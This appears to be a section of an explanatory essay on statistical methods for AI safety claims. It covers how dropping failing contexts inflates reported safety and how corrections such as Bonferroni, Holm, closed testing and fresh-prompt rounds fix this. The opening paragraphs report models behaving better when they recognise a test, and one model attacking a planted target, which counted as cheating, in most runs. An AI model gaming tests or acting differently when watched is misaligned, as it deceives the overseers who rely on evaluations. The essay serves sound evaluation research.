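Test results can overstate or understate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main tests around difficult cases, so their failure rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and may be harder to find than expected. Patients in drug trials are often unrepresentative too, but tumours cannot recognise that they are being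 tested.

A perfect score on one test doesn't settle how a model will behave in other contexts. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding software, where an attack would count as cheating. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI warns that the result covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks. To get closer to real use, OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, but outside customers may use the model differently.

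### Is the penalty a side issue?

A sceptic could use Anthropic's figures to argue that the penalty hardly matters. With σ and τ estimated from its single-request results, keeping only the areas that looked better than average would lower the reported failure rate by about 1.85 points. Luck would account for 0.03 of those points, and the rest would come from leaving out areas where the model really is worse. A stricter significance level would correct only for the luck. If the developer published every result, readers would not need α*. Unsuitable prompts and inconsistent graders are probably also bigger problems than luck.

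The sceptic could add that even medicine has not settled how strictly to control the family-wise error rate, a question that *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* leaves open. A correction that removes bias can also be so conservative that the estimate gets worse overall, so Berman and colleagues judge corrections partly by mean squared error, which counts random variation as well as bias. And if every extra context meant a stricter test, a developer might test fewer contexts.

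The sceptic is right about large tests in which the contexts differ widely. But many important tests are small, because long conversations and expert testing take time and money. With a margin of 14 points, luck can change a result a great deal. True failure rates may also be closer together than the sceptic expects. Developers have good reason to work hardest on the areas with the worst results, and to move on once an area meets their standard. If they do, many areas will end up close to the tolerance, and which ones pass will depend largely on luck, even in a large test.

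Publishing every result would solve much of the problem and give readers most of what they need to calculate the penalty. They would still need to know the rule for dropping contexts and whether there had been earlier attempts. Readers can usually ignore the penalty when a card reports every context from a large test. If a card pools a few dozen conversations from each of several selected contexts and doesn't mention the rest, they should distrust the figure, even though they can't calculate how far off it is.

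## How can a claim about selected contexts be made valid, and what does it cost?

A developer can correct for pruning more easily than a reader can, because the developer knows which contexts it tested and why it dropped some of them. Every correction starts from a complete list of the tested contexts. The simplest methods require little more than planning. The others let the developer choose contexts after seeing results, but they need more prompts or support a weaker claim.

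### Deciding before the test

The developer writes down the contexts, the tolerance, the number of prompts and the kind of claim before seeing any results. With a tolerance of 1%, a pooled claim needs 299 clean prompts in total, and an every-context claim needs 299 in each context under Berger's intersection–union test. To prune contexts and still reuse the results, the developer can fix the pruning rule in advance and calculate a stricter significance level for the pooled test, as basket trials do with α*.

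A developer who fixes the claim in advance can't respond to surprises. If one of ten languages fails, the claim about all ten fails too, however good the other nine results are. Trial statisticians usually advise naming a few plausible patient groups beforehand. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statisticians Senn and Harrell, who liken picking the group afterwards to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of naming a horse.

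Fixing an order as well as a list allows some flexibility without extra prompts. The developer ranks the languages in advance, starting with the one most likely to be safe, and tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level. The developer stops at the first failure and lists only the languages that passed before it. The list can contain a false entry only if the first unsafe language in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

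The method works well if safe languages come first in the order. Suppose the first ten languages each have a true failure rate of 0.1%. With 473 prompts and one allowed failure per language, the developer will list about 6.4 of them on average. But if an unsafe language comes first, the list will usually be empty.

Sometimes the order of testing is obvious. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, studied a personal assistant that reuses a stored answer when it is confident enough about what the user wants. Basu looked for the lowest confidence threshold that kept wrong reuse below 10%. Stricter thresholds always produce fewer errors, so Basu tested 100 thresholds from the strictest down. Testing in this order let the assistant answer 94.0% of requests from storage, compared with 73.8% when the same basic error bound was corrected for all 100 thresholds.

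### Choosing first and testing on fresh prompts

If the developer has no good order in mind, it can use a first round of tests to choose the contexts and a second round to support the claim. The first round can be small and still remove the worst contexts. If a model fails on 5% of prompts in some language, a test of 100 prompts in that language will show no failures only 0.6% of the time. The developer then writes down the list of chosen contexts and tests them on prompts that were not used in the first round.

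The second round needs as many clean prompts as a list fixed at the start would need, with no correction for the contexts dropped in the first round. But the fresh prompts have to be new in substance, because a reworded old prompt will tend to get the same result as the original.

Dropping the languages that fail the second round weakens its protection against false assurance, because it makes that round another round of selection. Suppose eight languages reach the second round, all with a true failure rate of 1%. The chance that all eight pass is practically zero, but if the developer drops the ones that fail and publishes the rest, the chance of a false assurance is 33%.

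The developer can avoid this by running a third round on the survivors, again with fresh prompts, or by planning from the start to judge the eight languages separately with a stricter test for each. The stricter test needs 505 clean prompts per language instead of 299.

Müller and colleagues point out that splitting the data reduces power, and that if the second step fails, the analyst is left with nothing. For AI developers, this matters most when human experts have to run or mark each conversation.

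### Paying for every context examined

A developer who wants to list whichever contexts pass, using a single round of results, has to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of contexts examined, including those that fail. With *k* contexts and a tolerance of 1%, the number of clean prompts each context needs is

*n* = ln(*k* / 0.05) / −ln(0.99), rounded up.

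| Contexts examined | Clean prompts needed in each | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 20 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

The number of prompts per context grows with the logarithm of *k*, so each doubling of the list adds only about 69 prompts to each context. Most of the total comes from testing more contexts, and the correction adds comparatively few prompts. This weakens the objection that a correction would discourage developers from testing widely.

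The resulting claim is that, with 95% confidence, every context on the list is below the tolerance, whichever contexts turn out to be on it. In the earlier example of twenty languages, half of them safe, 40% of uncorrected lists contained a false entry. With the correction and 597 prompts in each language, only 2.4% do.

Good languages are less likely to pass the larger test. A language with a failure rate of 0.1% gets through 597 prompts without a failure 55% of the time, compared with 74% for 300 prompts. The developer can raise the pass rate to 80% by planning a test of 818 prompts per language that tolerates one failure.

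Holm's method is never worse than Bonferroni's and is valid under the same conditions. The developer ranks the contexts by the strength of their evidence and tests the strongest at 5%/*k*, the next at 5%/(*k* − 1) and so on, stopping when a context doesn't pass. If all the contexts have the same number of prompts and no failures, Holm's method has no advantage, because the evidence is equally strong for each. But if nineteen languages have 597 clean prompts each and the twentieth has only 299, the twentieth doesn't pass under Bonferroni's method. Under Holm's, the other nineteen pass first, so the twentieth faces the ordinary 5% test and passes too.

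Developers may also want to shorten a list later, perhaps to the languages of one market. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, note that this is safe for lists from methods like Bonferroni's, which control the chance of any false entry, but not for lists from methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false entries. If a list of twenty languages has one false entry, the share is 5%. Cutting the list to four languages that include the false one raises the share to 25%.

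Geneticists often shorten lists in this way, keeping only the genes with the largest effects. Rianne de Heide of the University of Twente describes a recent remedy called *e-closure*. The analyst scores the evidence against each group of hypotheses and uses these scores to produce a menu of lists. All the lists are valid together, so the analyst can choose among them after seeing the results. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses, but de Heide and colleagues have found fast algorithms for several useful cases.

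### Bounds for any list chosen afterwards

E-closure builds on *closed testing*, a method from 1976 that Goeman and Solari put to a new use. The analyst chooses any set of hypotheses after seeing the data, and the method gives a limit on how many entries in that set are false. Applied to languages, it has three steps:

1. For every possible combination of languages, test at the 5% level whether *all* of them could be at or above the tolerance.
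2. Reject a combination only if the test also rejects every larger combination that contains it.
3. For the chosen list, find the largest combination within it that step 2 did not reject. The list contains at most that many unsafe languages, and the rest are safe.

This works because the test in step 1 wrongly rejects the combination of all the languages that really are unsafe at most 5% of the time. Whenever it doesn't reject that combination, step 2 can't reject any part of it either, so the limits for all possible lists are correct at once. The developer can therefore look at every limit and pick whichever list it prefers.

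In the invented ten-language test, six languages had no failures in 50 requests each, and the others had one, one, two and three. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the test in step 1 adds up the failures in each combination of languages. No language passes alone, because a model with a 5% failure rate has no failures in 50 requests 7.7% of the time.

Two clean languages together have 100 clean prompts, which would be enough alone. But step 2 also requires the test to reject the combination of those two with the worst language, and the three together have three failures in 150 prompts. A model at the tolerance would do at least that well 5.5% of the time, so the procedure does not reject the pair. Any three clean languages pass both steps. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at least four of the six clean languages have failure rates below 5%.

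If the developer had named the six languages in advance, it could have claimed that at least five were safe, one more than it can claim after choosing them from the results. At a tolerance of 1%, the same data support no claim about six languages chosen afterwards, and would support only "at least one is safe" if the developer had named them in advance.

Goeman and Solari found that accounting for selection similarly weakened the claim they could make from real data. They used measurements of 22 men to ask which of ten body dimensions help predict weight. An ordinary selection procedure picked four, all with p-values below 0.05. Closed testing supported only the claim that at least one of the four helps predict weight, or at least two if the researchers had picked the same four beforehand.

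A claim that at least four of six languages are safe can't mislead readers about which four, because it doesn't identify them. It is more useful to someone deciding whether to investigate further than to someone who speaks one of the six languages. Goeman and Solari designed their closed testing method for exploratory research, where a later experiment will check the promising results. In one of their examples, none of a drug's 16 candidate side effects was significant after standard corrections, but closed testing showed that the drug caused at least one of three digestive problems, without identifying which.

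The calculation can also become too large. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of *n* contexts, and Goeman and Solari put the practical limit at about 20 to 30 hypotheses unless the test allows shortcuts. A test that just adds up failures allows a shortcut when each language has the same number of prompts, because the analyst needs to check only the worst combinations of each size.

### Certifying many overlapping groups

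Contexts can overlap. A prompt might belong to Korean, to medical questions and to long conversations, and a developer might want a separate bound for each of these and for their intersections. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide bounds for a large collection of overlapping groups, all valid together. They use the bootstrap, the resampling method that also served to estimate luck on leaderboards. For failure rates, the procedure would be:

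1. List all the groups before looking at the results.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test results, with repeats allowed, and calculate each group's failure rate in it.
3. Measure how far each group's rate has moved from its original value, scaled so that tiny groups don't dominate, and record only the largest movement.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value *t** that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
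5. Add a margin based on *t** to each group's observed failure rate. Smaller groups get wider margins.

Since *t** allows for the largest movement in any group, the developer can choose any groups after seeing the results and their bounds still hold. Overlapping groups tend to move together, and the bootstrap accounts for this, so its margins can be narrower than Bonferroni's.

In one experiment, Cherian and Candès examined a method that predicts ranges of values designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time overall. To check whether it did much worse for some inputs, they divided the input scale into 1,275 overlapping intervals. With 95% confidence, the predicted ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. An audit of this size took less than seven seconds on a laptop.

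The guarantee is only approximate and improves with sample size. Cherian and Candès also tested a simpler version that issues pass certificates, with a 10% target for the chance of issuing any false certificate. In one simulation the actual rate was 14.5% with 100 observations, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. Each rate comes from 200 trials and is uncertain by about two or three percentage points, but 17% is too high to be chance. In two of the other three settings the rate stayed below 10% at every sample size, and in the third it never exceeded 10.5%.

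This method works especially poorly for very safe models. If a test has no failures, its resamples won't have any either, and without the scaling for group size the method would give an upper bound of 0%. A developer with few or no failures should use the exact formula with a Bonferroni correction instead.

Cherian and Candès control only the false discovery rate when flagging groups where a model does badly, because they consider a false warning less harmful than a false certificate. A developer could likewise use a stricter standard for calling a language safe than for warning about one.

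### Searching for a safe group

The methods so far start with a list of groups. A developer may instead want to search for a broad region where the model is safe, using many prompt features such as language, topic and length. Chiseling, a method from Cheng and colleagues, allows this as long as the analyst uses only results from outside the region to decide how to shrink it.

The developer might reveal a random fifth of the results and train a model on them to predict failures. The developer then cuts the prompts with the highest predicted risk, looks at their results, uses them to improve the prediction and cuts again. When the remaining region looks good, the developer tests it on the region's hidden results. If that test fails, the developer can cut further and test again, provided the tests share the 5% allowance. For example, two tests could use 2.53% each, because 1 − (1 − 0.0253)²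 is 5%.

Ordinary data splitting is a special case of chiseling in which the developer learns only from the first fifth. With chiseling, the developer also learns from every result cut away, and so usually finds a better region. Cheng and colleagues scored each method by how far the average in its region exceeded the cut-off, multiplied by the region's share of the population. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, chiseling's best score was 40% to 150% higher than the next-best method's. On data from a real survey experiment, it was 32% to 141% higher. Chiseling's inventors made these comparisons, but they let each rival method use its best split too.

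For yes-or-no outcomes from independent prompts, the error guarantee is exact and doesn't depend on how good the predictions are. But the claim is only about the region's average, so failures could still be concentrated in part of it. The developer also can't restore any part of the region once it has been cut. Chiseling is less useful when the prompts come from ten languages and nothing else is recorded about them, because the results in a dropped language would give the developer little help in choosing which language to drop next.

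Müller and colleagues aim for a claim about every member of the group instead of the average. In one safety example, they ask which patients have such a low risk of an adverse event that they don't need monitoring after a dose. Their methods select a set of patients so that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, every type of patient in the set exceeds the required chance of staying well. Such a claim remains true if the mix of patients later changes, whereas a claim about an average might not.

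This stronger claim requires an assumption about how risk varies. An earlier proof showed that, with continuous measurements such as drug exposure, a method that controls the error under every possible pattern of risk will select almost nobody. Müller and colleagues therefore offer one method that assumes a standard regression model and another that assumes only that risk moves in one direction, for example that more exposure to the drug never makes a patient safer. This second method tests the patients who should be safest first, then moves to those at higher expected risk until a test fails, like the fixed order of languages.

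In their simulations, both methods kept to the 10% error limit when the assumptions were right, but far exceeded it when the true pattern was curved and the analyst had assumed otherwise. In another case, the regression method selected some unsafe patients in nearly every large sample, although these patients made up a very small share of those selected. A developer could assume that failures never become rarer as conversations get longer, but would need a reason to believe this beyond the test results used for the selection, which are weak evidence for it.

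### The failure rate to report

Even with a valid pass or fail result, the developer must decide what failure rate to report, because the observed rate in the chosen contexts is too low. If the developer has fresh data, it can report the rate in those data. For clinical trials without fresh data, León and Anderson estimate the effect that the trial's standard analysis would have found had the group been chosen in advance.

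They keep the list of candidate groups fixed and randomly reweight the patients many times, using the same weights in every group. Each time, they reapply the selection rule and record how much the reweighting favoured the winner. The average of these gains estimates the luck in the original choice, so they subtract it, along with a smaller correction for the estimate's own error.

Reweighting works only if the analyst selects groups by the same measure that the report uses. If a developer ranked languages by an AI judge's scores but reported failure rates from human annotators, reweighting the annotators' results would simulate a selection that never took place.

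Selection also distorts the results for the contexts left out. In the earlier example of ten languages with a true failure rate of 5%, the rate in the dropped languages appeared to be 6.5%. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (León and Anderson, 2026) gives corrected bounds for both the selected group and everyone outside it. León and Anderson note that most earlier corrections covered only the selected group.

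The same work shows that the result depends heavily on the selection rule. León and Anderson simulated trials in which treatment harmed one group of patients, then searched for that group. The largest group that met their criteria included 84% to 90% of the harmed patients but was about three times too big. The largest group whose effect was within 20% of the most extreme effect was about the right size and wrongly included fewer than a tenth of the other patients. Readers of a pruned claim therefore need to know the selection rule as well as the result.

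These bounds are most reliable when one group is clearly ahead of the others. They are harder to justify when several groups are close, as is likely for contexts near the tolerance.

### When a context has too little data

No correction can make up for a context with very few results. Besides the overall error rate, Basu tried to guarantee an error rate below 10%, at 90% confidence, for each type of request. With the simplest bound, a type needed about 120 examples even if the assistant made no mistakes. In a data set with eight types, only requests to check a calendar qualified, with 167 examples, while the other types had between 32 and 78. Even for calendar checks, the assistant could answer only 60.7% of requests from storage. In a second data set with 20 types, none qualified.

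The figure of 120 partly reflects a loose bound. By an exact calculation, 22 examples without an error are enough at this tolerance and confidence level, so some of the smaller types might have qualified. But Basu tested each type separately and doesn't describe a correction for testing several. A Bonferroni correction for eight types would raise the minimum to 42. In the second data set, the largest type had 16 examples, which is too few by any method, because an assistant with a 10% error rate would get all 16 right 18.5% of the time.

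Basu suggests relying on the overall guarantee and monitoring each type of request without a guarantee of its own, or pooling similar types. That may be reasonable when a mistake means playing the wrong song, but in a safety claim a good average can still hide a bad context. The developer could instead say that it has too little data on the small contexts to make a claim about them. At a tolerance of 1%, this would apply to any context with fewer than 299 prompts.

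### A model report of a pruned claim

In the ten-language example, the developer could have kept its first results, run a second round and published something like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | In each of six languages, the model's failure rate on harmful requests of this kind is below 1%, at 95% confidence. |
| Contexts examined | Ten languages. We tested no others, and this was our first attempt. |
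| Rule, fixed before round one | Drop any language with a failure in round one. Make the claim only if every remaining language passes round two. |
| Round one, used only to choose | 50 prompts in each of the ten languages. |
| Contexts dropped | Four languages, with one, one, two and three failures in 50 prompts. The model still answers in these languages, and we make no safety claim about them. These results may overstate the failure rates, because we dropped the languages for their failures. |
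| Round two, used only to test | 473 new prompts in each of the six languages, from new templates. A language passes with at most one failure. |
| Results of round two | No failures in four languages and one failure in each of the other two. All six passed. |

The second round takes 2,838 prompts. The developer could have used 299 per language and allowed no failures, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in all six languages would pass that test only 17% of the time, compared with 60% for the larger one. For a pooled claim alone, 50 fresh prompts per language would have been enough if the model refused them all.

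Readers still have to trust that there were only ten languages and no earlier attempt. The developer can make this easier to check by giving an outside body its plan before the first round and access to the test logs afterwards.
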